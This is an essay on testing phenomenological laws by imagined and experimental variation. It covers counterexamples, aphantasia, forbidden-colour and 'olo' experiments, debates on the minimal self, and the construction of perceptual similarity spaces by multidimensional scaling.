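This answer works fairly well for colour and extent. A child can learn to use "green" correctly without considering what happens to a shrinking patch, and anyone who doubts the law can try the shrinking themselves. Schlick could still reply that we follow more rules than we can state, as English speakers do when they order adjectives. But Schlick seems to be right about "every tone has a pitch", since we have decided not to call a hiss a tone.

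Describing the case a law rules out without using the disputed word often helps. "A sound with no definite pitch" describes something everyone has heard, so the law that every tone has a definite pitch depended on the meaning of "tone", but "a sound with no loudness" describes nothing anyone could hear. Even then, failing to imagine a case is only evidence that it is impossible. Philosophers have long cited reddish green as an impossible colour, for example, and experimenters have since tried to get people to see it.

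### What a counterexample does

Husserl and Stein imagine a researcher who has concluded that perceiving a physical thing always involves seeing it. The researcher then meets someone blind from birth who perceives things in space by touch alone, and realizes that they had not varied perception far enough. According to the manuscript, the researcher has to treat the blind person's perception as a mere possibility, one more variant among others, and grasp that such perception is possible. The fact that it actually occurs is not what shows the mistake. Experience can alert us to an error in a law about essences, but it cannot justify the correction.

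This is hard to accept as it stands. Whatever actually happens is possible, so if the blind person really does perceive things by touch, the law is false, and nobody needs a further insight to know it. The manuscript is more convincing about the next step, since the researcher can't tell from that fact alone what law should replace the old one.

Rochus Sowa uses variation only to test laws, and he is mainly interested in the refutation. He would write the law as "every imaginable perception of a thing involves seeing", and one possible exception would overturn it. The exception can come from everyday life, a laboratory or somebody's imagination. In a passage that De Santis quotes, Sowa describes a search that goes from firm examples to firm counterexamples, and then to cases where it is doubtful whether the concept applies. A blind person, who perceives things without seeing them, is a firm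 counterexample. If the law had survived, Sowa would have called it valid for the time being.

An advantage of this account is that people who disagree can look for a case that would decide between them, instead of each insisting on what they have seen. It is less helpful in explaining where the laws come from, or why surviving a search for exceptions should count in a law's favour. Sowa also allows that for some laws we can see that no exception will ever turn up, which sounds much like the direct insight into essences he wanted to avoid.

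According to Richard Zaner, who wrote about the method in the early 1970s, the researcher never had a law. A law of essence has no exceptions, so a false one is an absurdity, and the researcher only believed they had found one. Mathematicians likewise say that there was no theorem if somebody produces a counterexample. Zaner also holds that further confirmations don't make a law more essential. His disagreement with Sowa is smaller than it looks, because both would give up the claim about seeing after a single counterexample, and both want the criticism to continue indefinitely. They differ over whether to use the word "law" for any statement put forward as one or only for a true one.

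Belt focuses more on the next step, in which the researcher adds the blind person's perception to the variants and goes through the series again. Suppose the researcher compares a hand exploring a cup with an eye looking at one. The hand reaches the rim and then the handle, and the eye sees the front but not the back. Perhaps, then, anyone who perceives a thing perceives only part of it at a time. On Belt's account, the enlarged series both exposes the gap in the old claim and directly supports the new one. The new claim may also need correcting. Fingers closed around a marble touch its front and back at once, though not its inside, so the researcher would have to say more exactly what "part" means.

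Belt's advice is the most useful of the three for someone doing a study. But Belt contrasts refining a claim with refuting it, and here the researcher has to do both. As Sowa says, the old statement is false, however much the researcher learns by replacing it. Revision can also be too easy, since the researcher could have retreated to "every visual perception of a thing involves seeing", which no case could contradict. A revision is worth having if it covers both blind and sighted people and could still turn out to be wrong.

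The story also partly supports Schütz. This researcher thought of touch only after meeting a person who relied on it, even though anyone can shut their eyes and feel the edge of a table.

### People who have no mental images

Husserl wants people to imagine the variants, not just think of them in words, and some people can't do this. In a survey published in 1880, the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table as it had been that morning. Some described a scene about as bright as the real one. Many of the scientists he asked protested that they had no mental images and had taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech.

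In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues coined the term "aphantasia" for a lifelong lack of voluntary visual imagery. Most of the 21 people they described still had images in their dreams. Later surveys suggest that about 1% of people have no visual imagery, and about 4% have either none or only very faint images.

These surveys ask people to rate their own images, so the differences might lie partly in how people talk. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson used a more indirect measure. When each eye looks at a different pattern, people see one pattern at a time, and picturing one of them beforehand usually makes it more likely to appear first. In a group of 15 people with aphantasia, trying to picture a pattern had no such effect. This suggests that people with aphantasia differ in more than how they describe their experience.

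People without mental images can still solve problems about shapes. Zeman and colleagues had earlier studied a man who lost his mental images after a heart procedure. He could still judge accurately whether two drawings showed the same solid figure from different angles, although his response times followed an unusual pattern. Even people with vivid imagery often have to manage without it. Descartes pointed out that nobody can form a distinct picture of a figure with a thousand sides, though it is easy to understand what one is.

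The method therefore does not require vivid images. The researcher must be able to tell whether a changed case still belongs to the kind, but does not have to picture it. A person with aphantasia can use perceived examples instead, such as a patch shrinking on a screen or a note fading. Some people who cannot picture things can also imagine sounds.

When nobody can produce a case, a person without mental images has to reason from a description. Schlick's objection is then more pressing, because the conclusion may depend on how words are used in the description. People who can picture the case may trust their image just because it is vivid. It would be sensible for a study to record, for each judgment, whether the person perceived the case, pictured it or reasoned about it.

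### Signs that a variation stopped too soon

The first thing to check in such a study is where the variants came from. If they all involve one sense, one kind of music or one sort of person, the author may have repeated the mistake of the researcher who thought only of seeing. A reader can test this by trying to think of a variant outside that range. If one comes to mind quickly, the author probably did not look for long.

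Another sign is that the author changed each feature but never tried to remove it. For example, a study of colour might report square, round and star-shaped patches but never a patch that shrinks towards nothing.

One should also be suspicious if every example fits. A serious attempt to break a law about tones will turn up hisses, clicks and hums, and the author should explain how they dealt with these cases. Authors sometimes tighten a definition to exclude an awkward case they have found. That may be legitimate, but the law then covers less than it did at the start, and the author should say so in the conclusion.

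Claiming that something is unthinkable is a weak argument unless the author describes how they tried to think it. In a good report, the author describes what they changed, in what order, and at which point the thing disappeared or turned into something else, so that a sceptical reader can follow the same steps. If the only evidence is that no counterexample came to mind, the author has shown only what one person managed to imagine on one occasion.

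Finally, a reader can start again from a distant example, such as a foghorn if the author began with a violin. If this leads to a shorter law, the author probably considered only examples fairly similar to the violin.

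## Using unusual and induced experiences to test imagined limits

Most people cannot imagine a colour that looks reddish and greenish in the same place. Purple looks both red and blue, and orange looks both red and yellow, but people who try to combine red and green in this way usually imagine brown, yellow or nothing at all. "No colour is both reddish and greenish" therefore looks like the kind of law that Husserl wanted. One person who saw such a colour would refute it, but establishing that anyone has is difficult.

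### A colour both red and green

This law had support from physiology as well as from imagination. In 1872 the German physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that red and green oppose each other in vision, as blue and yellow do. Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors*, by the vision researchers Vincent Billock and Brian Tsou, compares this to the muscles of the upper arm, since nobody can bend and straighten an arm at once. On Hering's theory, any path from red to green in the space of colours must pass through grey, yellow or blue. Some philosophers, inspired by Wittgenstein, thought that the concepts of red and green themselves exclude a mixture, although according to Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, Wittgenstein may never have made up his mind.

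*On seeing reddish green and yellowish blue* (Crane and Piantanida, 1983) reported a way round the limit. Our eyes constantly make small movements, and an image that stays fixed on the retina fades. The visual system then fills the faded area with the surrounding colour. In a 1963 experiment, people looked at a green disc on an orange background while a device held the disc's image still on the retina. After several seconds they saw only orange. Crane and Piantanida put a red stripe next to a green one and covered the outer edges of the pair with black. An eye tracker moved mirrors to hold the border between the stripes, but not the black edges, still on the retina. The faded area now had red on one side and green on the other.

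Their observers, dozens of people according to Live Science's *Red-Green & Blue-Yellow*, saw different things. Some saw a regular array of tiny red and green dots, and some islands of one colour on a background of the other. Others saw a colour they had never seen before, greener towards the green edge and redder towards the red one. A few, including an artist with a large colour vocabulary, could not name it.

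Vision researchers mostly ignored the result, partly because it was inconsistent and partly because the eye tracker was expensive and hard to use. Billock, Gleason and Tsou (2001), in *Perception of forbidden colors in retinally stabilized equiluminant images*, suspected that the inconsistency came from brightness. People differ in how bright a given red looks beside a given green, and a difference in brightness helps keep a border visible. The team therefore matched the brightness of the two colours for each observer by finding the intensities at which switching rapidly between them produced the least flicker.

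They tested seven observers, all specialists in vision and two of them authors of the paper. With matched colours, six of the seven saw forbidden colours, while the seventh person's vision went grey every time. But those six did not all see a single colour that was both red and green. The counts for each kind of report, which overlap because one person could see different things on different trials, were:

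| What the observer saw | Observers (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Red fading into green, with a wide region between that seemed both | 5 |
| One colour through the other, as if at two depths | 4 |
| One uniform colour, as clearly red and green as purple is red and blue | 4 |
| The two colours abruptly changing sides | 4 |

The second row doesn't contradict the law, since a red film in front of a green wall is two colours in two places. The fourth row doesn't contradict it either. The uniform colour does, and the wide middle region of the first row probably does too. When one colour was much brighter than the other, people seldom saw mixtures and instead saw textures such as "red dust on a field of green". This partly explains why Crane and Piantanida's observers had disagreed.

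Po-Jang Hsieh and Peter Tse published a contrary result in 2006. They objected that the earlier studies relied entirely on what people said, since a person who has no word for a colour may still be seeing an ordinary one. Hsieh and Tse had participants stare at the stripes until the borders faded, then adjust a patch on the screen until it matched the colour they saw. For red and green stripes, the participants set the patch to an ordinary brown.

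Matching is a better test than naming, but Hsieh and Tse did not repeat the original conditions. They used no eye tracker and, as Macpherson points out, did not match the brightness of the colours. Billock told Live Science that he had tried steady staring and did not see the same colours. His own team had also obtained muddy, olive-like mixtures when the brightness was unequal. In addition, a participant who is required to set a patch has to choose some colour, so unless participants can answer that nothing matches, the method may record an unfamiliar colour as the nearest familiar one. Part of the objection still holds, however, because Billock's team never asked their observers to attempt a match.

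Livitz, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving Opponent Hues in Color Induction Displays*, used neither an eye tracker nor a leading question. They used the fact that a purple surround makes whatever it encloses look greener. If the enclosed figure is red, the surround adds an induced green to the red without any green light reaching that part of the eye. Twenty-one people looked at a diamond drawn in thin coloured lines, and ten looked at a solid one. Only one participant, an author who took part in both experiments, knew what the study was about.

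In the main task, participants moved back and forth along a series of colours from green (0) to red (1) and marked where greenness stopped and where redness began, so they never had to say whether a colour was both. They did this ten times and from both ends, because people tend to keep seeing a colour they have just been seeing. If someone marks the end of greenness at 0.4 and the start of redness at 0.5, the gap between them is yellow, as Hering would expect. If they mark the end of greenness at 0.6 instead, the colours between 0.5 and 0.6 look both red and green to them. Almost everyone had a gap when there was no purple surround, but about 70% had an overlap when there was one. When asked afterwards to name the colours, about two-thirds of the people with an overlap called its middle reddish green or reddish yellowish green.

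This design is the most convincing of the four, since the participants could not easily have guessed the result and then reported it. Its weakness, listed in the second row of the table, is that displays of this kind often look like a transparent film over a background, so people may have seen red in one layer and green in another. Livitz and colleagues reply that their results would require two films, for which they see no evidence, but they admit that their data do not rule out this explanation.

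The philosopher Michael Newall, whose unpublished work Macpherson describes, applies the same overlap test to painted skies. In some pictures of sunset, blue passes into yellow without visible green. Newall asks how far up the yellow extends, however faintly, and how far down the blue extends. If the two regions overlap, the viewer sees a bluish yellow where they do, although the paint there is a pale grey.

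Together, these studies make reddish green a bad example of an impossible colour. They don't establish how many people can see it, and a study that combined an eye tracker with a matching task would do more to settle the matter than another set of descriptions. If the colour is real, the structure of colour experience is richer than Hering thought, because a continuous series of shades runs from red to green without passing through grey, yellow or blue. Macpherson notes that a map of the colours would need an extra dimension to include it.

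After the experiment, two of the seven observers in Billock and colleagues' study independently said that they could now imagine reddish green and yellowish blue. The ability was temporary, but it let them carry out an imagined variation that they couldn't before. Their earlier failure therefore reflected the colours they had seen rather than a limit on what a colour can be.

### A green outside the normal range

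We see colour using three kinds of light-sensitive cells in the retina, the L, M and S cones, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The L and S ranges together cover the whole M range, so ordinary light cannot stimulate M cones without also stimulating L or S cones.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to do this with a laser. They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's movements while the laser delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second, aimed only at M cones. Participants kept their gaze on a point and saw a square beside it, a little under one degree wide, or roughly twice the width of the full moon. The team named the colour of pure M-cone stimulation "olo".

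The team's best estimate is that the target cell absorbed only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and its neighbours absorbed the rest, so people saw a colour only part of the way to the ideal olo.

Five people took part and made 222 colour matches. Three of them were co-authors, who did not know which condition they were seeing, and the other two belonged to one of the laboratories involved. To test whether the colour lay outside the normal range, the team asked participants to match it with light of a single wavelength, which is the most saturated light there is. (A saturated colour has little white or grey in it.) All the participants found that they first had to add white to olo. If *W* is the white they added and *M* the single-wavelength light that then matched, we have

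olo + *W* = *M*, and so olo = *M* − *W*.

Olo is the colour one would get by removing white from a colour that already contains as little as ordinary light allows. The matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres, which normally look teal. Participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish" and always rated its saturation 4, the highest rating, compared with an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights.

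The control condition makes these reports persuasive. On randomly chosen trials, the team moved each dose so that it landed about two cones away from its target. The laser, the eye drops and the bite bar that held the participant's head were the same, but the colour participants saw shifted back towards the ordinary colour of the laser. In another test, participants could reliably report the tilt of a red line on an olo background when the doses landed correctly, but could only guess when the doses missed.

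The dispute about olo is over whether it is a new colour. John Mollon, an expert on visual perception, writes in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025) that it is a teal or peacock green, more saturated than any we would normally see, rather than a new hue. The vision researcher John Barbur makes the same objection in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*, calling it a more saturated green. Fong and colleagues describe it similarly, as a "blue-green of unprecedented saturation". Mollon also thinks people may have seen such a colour before. Earlier researchers had dulled the L cones with strong red light and then shown green, which gives a similar but fleeting effect. Anyone can try something related by staring at a blue-green patch for a while and then looking at a bright orange one, which is supposed to look more orange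 than any ordinary surface.

The objection seems right, and it limits what we can learn about imagination from olo. Nobody had claimed that a greener green was inconceivable. A person who has seen a series of increasingly saturated greens can at least think of the series continuing. Olo extends the accepted map of colours in a direction it already has, whereas reddish green would add a connection between colours that the map leaves out. The experiment does show that the edge of the map depends on our cones. Taking the most saturated green in nature to be the most saturated green possible would have been the same mistake as inferring a highest possible pitch from the limits of human hearing.

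### What to ask about a reported exception

These two cases suggest four questions a reader should ask before giving up a law because of someone's unusual experience. The first is whether the person meant the report literally. Some of Billock's observers spoke of "green with a red sheen", which could describe one colour or two. The second is whether the law is about that kind of experience. A law about hues isn't broken by seeing red behind green, or by seeing a saturated teal. The third is whether anybody else had the experience, especially anybody who did not know what the researchers were hoping for. The fourth is what else the intervention changed. Fong's team could answer this by moving the laser a few thousandths of a millimetre. Drugs and illnesses allow no comparable check, and people who report on their effects often have to describe something much harder to put into words than a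 colour.

### Whether every experience is felt as one's own

When I taste coffee, there is the taste, and also the fact that I am the one tasting it. I don't have to work this out, as I might work out whose cup it is. The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi calls this feature "for-me-ness" and holds that every experience has it. It is the way the taste is present to the person who has it and to nobody else. It is not an additional sensation and requires no thought about oneself. Zahavi also calls it the minimal self, to distinguish it from the self with a name, a past and opinions.

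It is hard to imagine an experience without this feature. If I try to imagine a pain that nobody feels as theirs, I seem to end up imagining my own pain or somebody else's. Defenders of the law take this failure as evidence for it, while critics look for people who have had experiences that the rest of us cannot imagine.

Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts in their minds that are not their own, a symptom psychiatrists call thought insertion. In a case C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a woman said that when she looked out at her garden, a television presenter's thoughts came into her mind, and that he "treats my mind like a screen". If we take her report literally, she had conscious thoughts that did not feel like her own.

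A common reply uses Shaun Gallagher's distinction between the sense of producing a thought and the sense of being the one who undergoes it. The two usually occur together but can separate, just as someone pushed by a stranger knows that their own body is moving but that they did not move it. On this account, the woman lacked only the sense of producing the thought. But that can't fully explain her experience, because a tune stuck in one's head also comes without any intention to think of it, and hardly anyone takes it to be another person's thought.

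Mads Gram Henriksen, the psychiatrist Josef Parnas and Zahavi (2019) offer a different reply in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*. They accept that for-me-ness itself has changed, but argue that it is disturbed rather than absent. Thought insertion seldom starts suddenly. Long before it, many patients describe thoughts that feel anonymous or oddly distant, or that seem to sit in a particular part of the head. Patients also complain about the alien thought because it occurs in their own mind, where they alone have to endure it, and they would have no reason to complain about a thought that was in no way present to them.

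This reply is strong against the simple reading of the symptom, because it shows that the patient is aware of the thought and knows where it is. It is less clear that it shows the thought still feels like theirs, since a person with a splinter also knows whose finger it is in without feeling that the splinter is part of them. The defenders would answer that for-me-ness requires only that the thought be present to this person from the inside, and that they never meant "mine" in the sense in which a finger is mine. But then the law comes close to the claim that whoever has an experience has it, which Schlick would have recognised as a statement about words.

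After large doses of psilocybin, LSD or DMT, and sometimes after ketamine, people report that their self dissolved. In *Looking for the Self*, Raphaël Millière (2017) argues that these reports count against the view that every experience involves awareness of oneself. But the reports vary. Millière and colleagues (2018) distinguish losing one's stream of thoughts about one's own life from losing the sense of having a body with a place in the world. Somebody may lose one and keep the other. Neither loss alone counts against the minimal self, which is supposed to need neither a life story nor a felt body. A counterexample would have to be an experience that lacked every form of self-awareness.

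Questionnaires don't distinguish well between a self that seems to vanish and one that seems to spread. Matthew Nour and colleagues (2016) tested an eight-item scale of ego dissolution on 691 people who had taken various drugs. Some items are about the self dissolving, and others are about feeling at one with the universe. Someone whose self seemed to spread rather than vanish could therefore also score high.

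The philosopher Thomas Metzinger raised a puzzle about reports of ego dissolution in *Being No One* (2003). Someone who says "I was there, and there was no I" seems to contradict themselves, and if the episode belonged to nobody, it is odd that this person remembers it as part of their past. The puzzle is less damaging than it looks, because a person can use "I" today to say which body the episode took place in without implying that anything felt like an "I" at the time. Sascha Benjamin Fink's *Look Who's Talking!* (2020) similarly argues that people can report several kinds of ego dissolution without contradiction.

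Memory is the more serious problem, because the doses that produce these episodes also disturb attention, the sense of time and memory formation. Someone who remembers lights and patterns but no self may have had no sense of self, or may have had one and not remember it. Nobody has a control for drugs comparable to the displaced laser doses. Such a control would remove the sense of self and leave everything else unchanged.

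Experienced meditators are better placed, since many can enter the state repeatedly without a drug. Alex Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, asked meditators about "pure awareness", a state that is supposed to involve awareness and little or nothing else. They received 3,627 responses to an online survey in five languages and could use 1,403 of them. Participants rated 92 statements, and their answers fell into twelve groups, which together accounted for 44% of the variation. One group concerned emptiness and self-awareness without an ego.

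This makes it very unlikely that such reports are peculiar to one teacher or school. The survey doesn't show how common the state is, because it was meant for people who believed they had been in that state. The participants were also rating sentences the researchers had written, and many had learned from their traditions what they ought to find. The twelve groups show which answers tend to occur together across people, not which features any single experience had.

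Toby Woods, Jennifer Windt and Olivia Carter (2022) reviewed 135 expert texts from three meditation traditions that aim at a "contentless" state, one without thoughts, images or perceptions. They found that the texts attribute many qualities to this state, including wakefulness, calm, joy and a sense of freedom, and that the state is not quite the same in all three traditions. It therefore has some content in many cases, and perhaps in most.

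Even a state with no content would primarily refute a different law, that every experience is an experience of something. Zahavi's side can accept such a state and say that for-me-ness remains in its barest form when thoughts and perceptions stop. Metzinger, who collected more than 500 meditators' reports in *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), thinks awareness can know itself without being anyone's awareness. The two sides may well agree about what the meditators describe, but they disagree about whether awareness that is aware of itself already counts as a self. More reports of the same state will not settle that disagreement.

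The critics have argued more successfully against stronger versions of the law. It is no longer plausible that every experience includes a sense of producing one's thoughts, of having a body or of being a person with a history. Defenders of the weakest version should describe an experience that would count against it, without using the words "mine" or "for me". If they can't, experiences of thought insertion, drugs and meditation cannot test that version.

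### Simulation as a source of variations

Tom Froese and Gallagher (2010), in *Phenomenology and Artificial Life*, propose computer simulation as another way to get past the limits of imagination. Artificial life researchers build simulated organisms to study life as it could be, as well as life as it is. Froese and Gallagher see this as similar to Husserl's free variation. The researcher specifies a possible creature, runs the program and sees what follows, including consequences too complicated to work out in one's head.

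Suppose a simulated vehicle has two light sensors, each connected to the motor of the wheel on the opposite side. The sensor nearer the light drives the far wheel faster, so the vehicle turns towards the light. It has no inner picture of where the light is, so it is a counterexample to the supposed law that a creature needs such a picture to steer towards a light.

Belt objects that nobody sees the result of a simulation intuitively. Someone who reads a program's output has no variant in mind to judge, only the output. This objection doesn't affect the vehicle, because the law was about behaviour, and anyone can watch the vehicle turn. But it is decisive for laws about experience, because to count a simulated creature as a case of experience without for-me-ness, we would first have to know that it has experiences, and nothing on the screen can show us that.

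Simulation can still help to explain how a disputed experience might be possible, as Billock and colleagues showed with a model of reddish green. They supposed that red and green cells in the brain compete, much as two species compete for the same food. Let *R* and *G* be the activity of the two groups, and *r* and *g* the signals that reach them from the eye. In simplified form, the model is

d*R*/d*t* = *R* · (*r* − *aR* − *bG*)

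d*G*/d*t* = *G* · (*g* − *cG* − *eR*).

The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly each group limits its own activity, while *b* and *e* set how strongly each suppresses the other. When the suppression is strong enough, one group silences the other, so the result is red or green but never both, as Hering held. If *b* and *e* are zero, *R* settles at *r*/*a* and *G* at *g*/*c*, and both groups remain active at once. The team suggests that holding an image still on the retina switches off the suppression, though they say the mechanism is unknown.

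The model removes one reason to disbelieve the seven observers, namely that no visual system could produce what they described. But the team built it after hearing the reports, and chose its constants to fit older measurements of ordinary colours. The model also adds no new reports to those of the seven observers.

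## Varying stimuli to measure how similar experiences are

People who have seen orange can say that it is more like red than like blue, even though they cannot describe it to someone who has never seen it. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who credits Schlick with the idea that we can communicate the form of experience even if we cannot communicate its content. An experimenter can therefore change a stimulus, ask how alike the resulting experiences are, and repeat this until there are enough answers to build a quality space.

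*Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* lists such spaces for timbre, vowels, odours, gloss, gestures and the feel of textures. For each, researchers want to know how many dimensions the space has and what its geometry is.

Both results depend on which stimuli the experimenter uses and what the experimenter assumes about them. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes how Hans Henning mapped odours in 1916. Henning and two collaborators settled on six primary odours during a walk through a botanical garden. Participants then arranged unlabelled odours in lines by similarity, and Henning concluded that odours fill a prism with a primary at each of its six corners. In 1927 Dimmick objected that Henning had no statistical evidence for the six primaries. An experimenter who assumes six primaries is likely to find a shape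 with six corners. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions odour has.

### Three ways of asking

The most direct way to measure how similar two experiences are is to present the two stimuli and ask people to rate their similarity or difference with a number. With *n* stimuli there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so fourteen colours make only 91 pairs. But people use numbers differently. Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*, asked people to rate colour differences from 0 to 7. Most people's ratings averaged around 5, but several people's averaged below 3.5. The people with low averages may have seen smaller differences than the others, or may just have been reluctant to use high numbers.

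Choosing among three stimuli avoids this problem. The experimenter asks which of two colours is more like a third, or which of the three is the odd one out. Participants don't have to convert an impression into a number, but the possible questions multiply quickly as colours are added. Fourteen colours make 364 triples. Zimnicki and Rogers used 58 colours in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, which make 30,856 triples. That is far more than anyone could judge, so a study of that size has to rely on a sample.

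A third method is to find out which stimuli people can tell apart. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, showed eight people three rounded objects for one second. Two had the same colour, and participants had to pick out the third, which differed slightly. This is also an odd-one-out task, but it has a correct answer, so the experimenter can score it without relying on anyone's idea of similarity. The team defined the threshold as the colour difference at which people chose correctly two times in three, compared with one time in three by guessing.

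Measuring colour discrimination takes many trials, because the threshold depends on both the starting colour and the direction of the change. Hong's team used a program that chose each new trial to be as informative as possible, and a model that assumed thresholds vary smoothly from one colour to the next. Even so, they needed about 6,000 trials per person to cover colours of a single brightness, and they used another 6,000 to check the result.

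Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, used a method somewhere between discrimination and rating. Eight observers adjusted a disc inside a coloured ring until the two looked "notably" different in quality. These differences were about ten times as large as the smallest ones people can detect. Each observer decided what counted as notable, but the team found that this mostly made one person's differences larger or smaller than another's by the same factor throughout colour space.

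### Felt similarity or discrimination

The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal disagree about which judgments a quality space should be built from. Clark orders qualities by how similar they are, which in practice means asking people. Rosenthal uses only people's ability to tell stimuli apart, because he thinks that mental qualities are whatever gives us this ability, and that they can occur without being conscious. Judging that orange is more like red than like blue seems to require conscious experience of the colours, but telling two colours apart may not, and animals that cannot report anything can do it.

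This suits Rosenthal's purpose, but it is a drawback for anyone studying what experiences are like. If someone could discriminate between colours without experiencing them, a discrimination space would describe that person and us equally well. We would then need a further argument to show that the space describes experience.

Two shades may be hard to tell apart because they look almost the same, or because each looks slightly different from one moment to the next. Hong and colleagues point out that a threshold reflects the size of the change relative to the noise, and that their data could equally come from varying noise or from an uneven response to the stimuli. Only an uneven response would necessarily mean that the shades are closer together in experience.

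However, a space built from discrimination can explain results from other tasks. Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2020), in *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries*, derived a measure of colour distance for each person from discrimination and matching experiments. They then asked people to match two colours shown against different surrounds, which change how a colour looks. The effects of the surrounds followed a symmetrical pattern when measured in each person's own colour distances. This suggests that discrimination is related to how colours look.

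Discrimination only measures short distances, though. To say how far red is from green, Rosenthal has to add up many barely noticeable steps, as in Fechner's scale. Much of the recent work on colour tests whether the sum matches the difference people feel.

### From a table of judgments to a map

Multidimensional scaling makes a map from similarity judgments, much as we could redraw a map of a dozen cities from only the distances between them. A computer places a point for each stimulus, compares the distances between the points with the judgments, and moves the points until it can't improve the fit. The city map might come out upside down or mirrored, even with the right distances. The directions on a similarity map are also arbitrary, so the researcher has to find out whether one of them corresponds to, say, brightness.

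The best-known example uses data that Gösta Ekman published in 1954. According to RDocumentation, an online manual for the statistical language R, 31 people rated the similarity of every pair of 14 colours from 0 (none) to 4 (identical). The colours were lights with wavelengths from 434 nanometres (violet) to 674 nanometres (red).

We can assume that a higher similarity rating means a shorter distance, but we don't know whether the step from 3 to 4 covers as much distance as the step from 1 to 2. Shepard (1962), in *The analysis of proximities*, described a program that required only the assumption that similarity falls as distance grows, according to some fixed but unknown rule. In the second part of the paper, Shepard tested the program on artificial data by distorting the distances in a known arrangement of points and checking whether the program could recover the arrangement.

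When Shepard applied the program to Ekman's ratings, the colours formed a ring with a gap between violet and red, although nothing in the program required a ring. Wavelengths lie on a line, with violet and red at opposite ends, but people had judged violet to be more like red than like green. Newton had arranged the colours in a circle in 1704.

The usual measure of error is called stress, and Joseph Kruskal introduced it in 1964. Let *d* be the distance between two points on the map. Let *d*\* be the number closest to it that respects the order of the judgments, with the closeness measured over all pairs together. Then

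stress = √( Σ(*d* − *d*\*)² / Σ*d*² ),

where both sums run over all pairs.

Suppose a map puts three sounds, P, Q and R, on a line at 0, 1 and 3. The distances are 1 for PQ, 2 for QR and 3 for PR. But the listener judged P and Q most alike, then P and R, then Q and R, so the distances for PR and QR are in the wrong order. The closest numbers that fit the listener's order are 1 for PQ and 2.5 for each of the others. The errors are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the stress is √(0.5/14), or about 0.19. Moving P between Q and R, closer to Q, would reduce the stress to zero.

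Voteview's *The Color Circle* gives a stress of 0.0316 when the points can go anywhere in the plane, and 0.0374 when the program also pulls them towards a perfect circle. The circle therefore fits nearly as well as the best arrangement in a plane.

Low stress is weaker evidence when the map has many dimensions, because each added dimension makes the judgments easier to fit. With fourteen colours, twelve dimensions are enough to reproduce any ranking, even a random one. A researcher should therefore report the stress for one, two, three and more dimensions, and look for the point after which it hardly falls. An even better test is whether the map predicts judgments that the program did not use.

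### Four hues in a ring

Shepard's program can only produce maps in ordinary flat space. A ring of four hues shows why this matters. Red is next to yellow and blue and opposite green, and neighbours differ by 1.

If opposites differ by 1.41, the hues fit at the corners of a square, since the diagonal of a square with sides of 1 is √2.

Now suppose opposites differ by 2. Yellow is then 1 from red and 1 from green, while red and green are 2 apart. In flat space, yellow must therefore lie halfway along the straight line from red to green. But blue is also 1 from each, so it must lie at the same point as yellow, although the two are supposed to be 2 apart. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the line from red to green has only one midpoint in any number of dimensions. The four hues do fit on a circle of circumference 4 if we measure distances along the circle instead of across it.

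In a third case, opposites differ by only 1.2. The hues then fit in three dimensions but not in a plane, with red and green about 0.53 above yellow and blue.

| Difference between neighbours | Difference between opposites | Where the hues fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Flat space with three dimensions |
| 1 | 1.41 | A plane |
| 1 | 2 | A circle, measured along its edge; no flat space |

All three cases give the same ranking, with every pair of neighbours more alike than either pair of opposites. A researcher who has only the ranking can't tell which case applies. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) makes the general point that stretching or compressing the distances without changing their order preserves every judgment about which of two pairs is more alike, but can change the number of dimensions and the curvature of the map.

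Shepard's method works because, in flat space, more stimuli usually leave the points less room to move. But testing more hues on Ekman's ring would not show whether the felt difference between two hues corresponds to the distance across the ring or around it. The distance across always increases with the distance around, up to the opposite side, so both distances rank the pairs identically, however many hues are tested.

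A ranking can still show that no arrangement along a single line would reproduce the judgments, and *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* describes a test for this. To go further, the researcher needs to know how large the differences are.

### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

Ordinary distances on a map satisfy three conditions. The distance from a point to itself is zero, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B (the triangle inequality). The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity judgments can violate all three.

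Tversky's best-known example concerns symmetry. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky explained this by the features people know about each country:

similarity of A to B = *θ* · (shared features) − *α* · (features of A only) − *β* · (features of B only).

The constants *θ*, *α* and *β* set how much each kind of feature counts. Tversky assumed that people attend more to A, the thing they are comparing, than to the thing they compare it with, so *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose someone knows five features that the countries share, ten that only China has and four that only North Korea has. With *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 5 − 0.8 = −0.8.

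This is hard to apply to colours, because nobody knows more facts about red than about orange. Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that people judged an off-red more similar to a typical red than the typical red to the off-red, but later studies of colours and faces have produced conflicting results about the direction.

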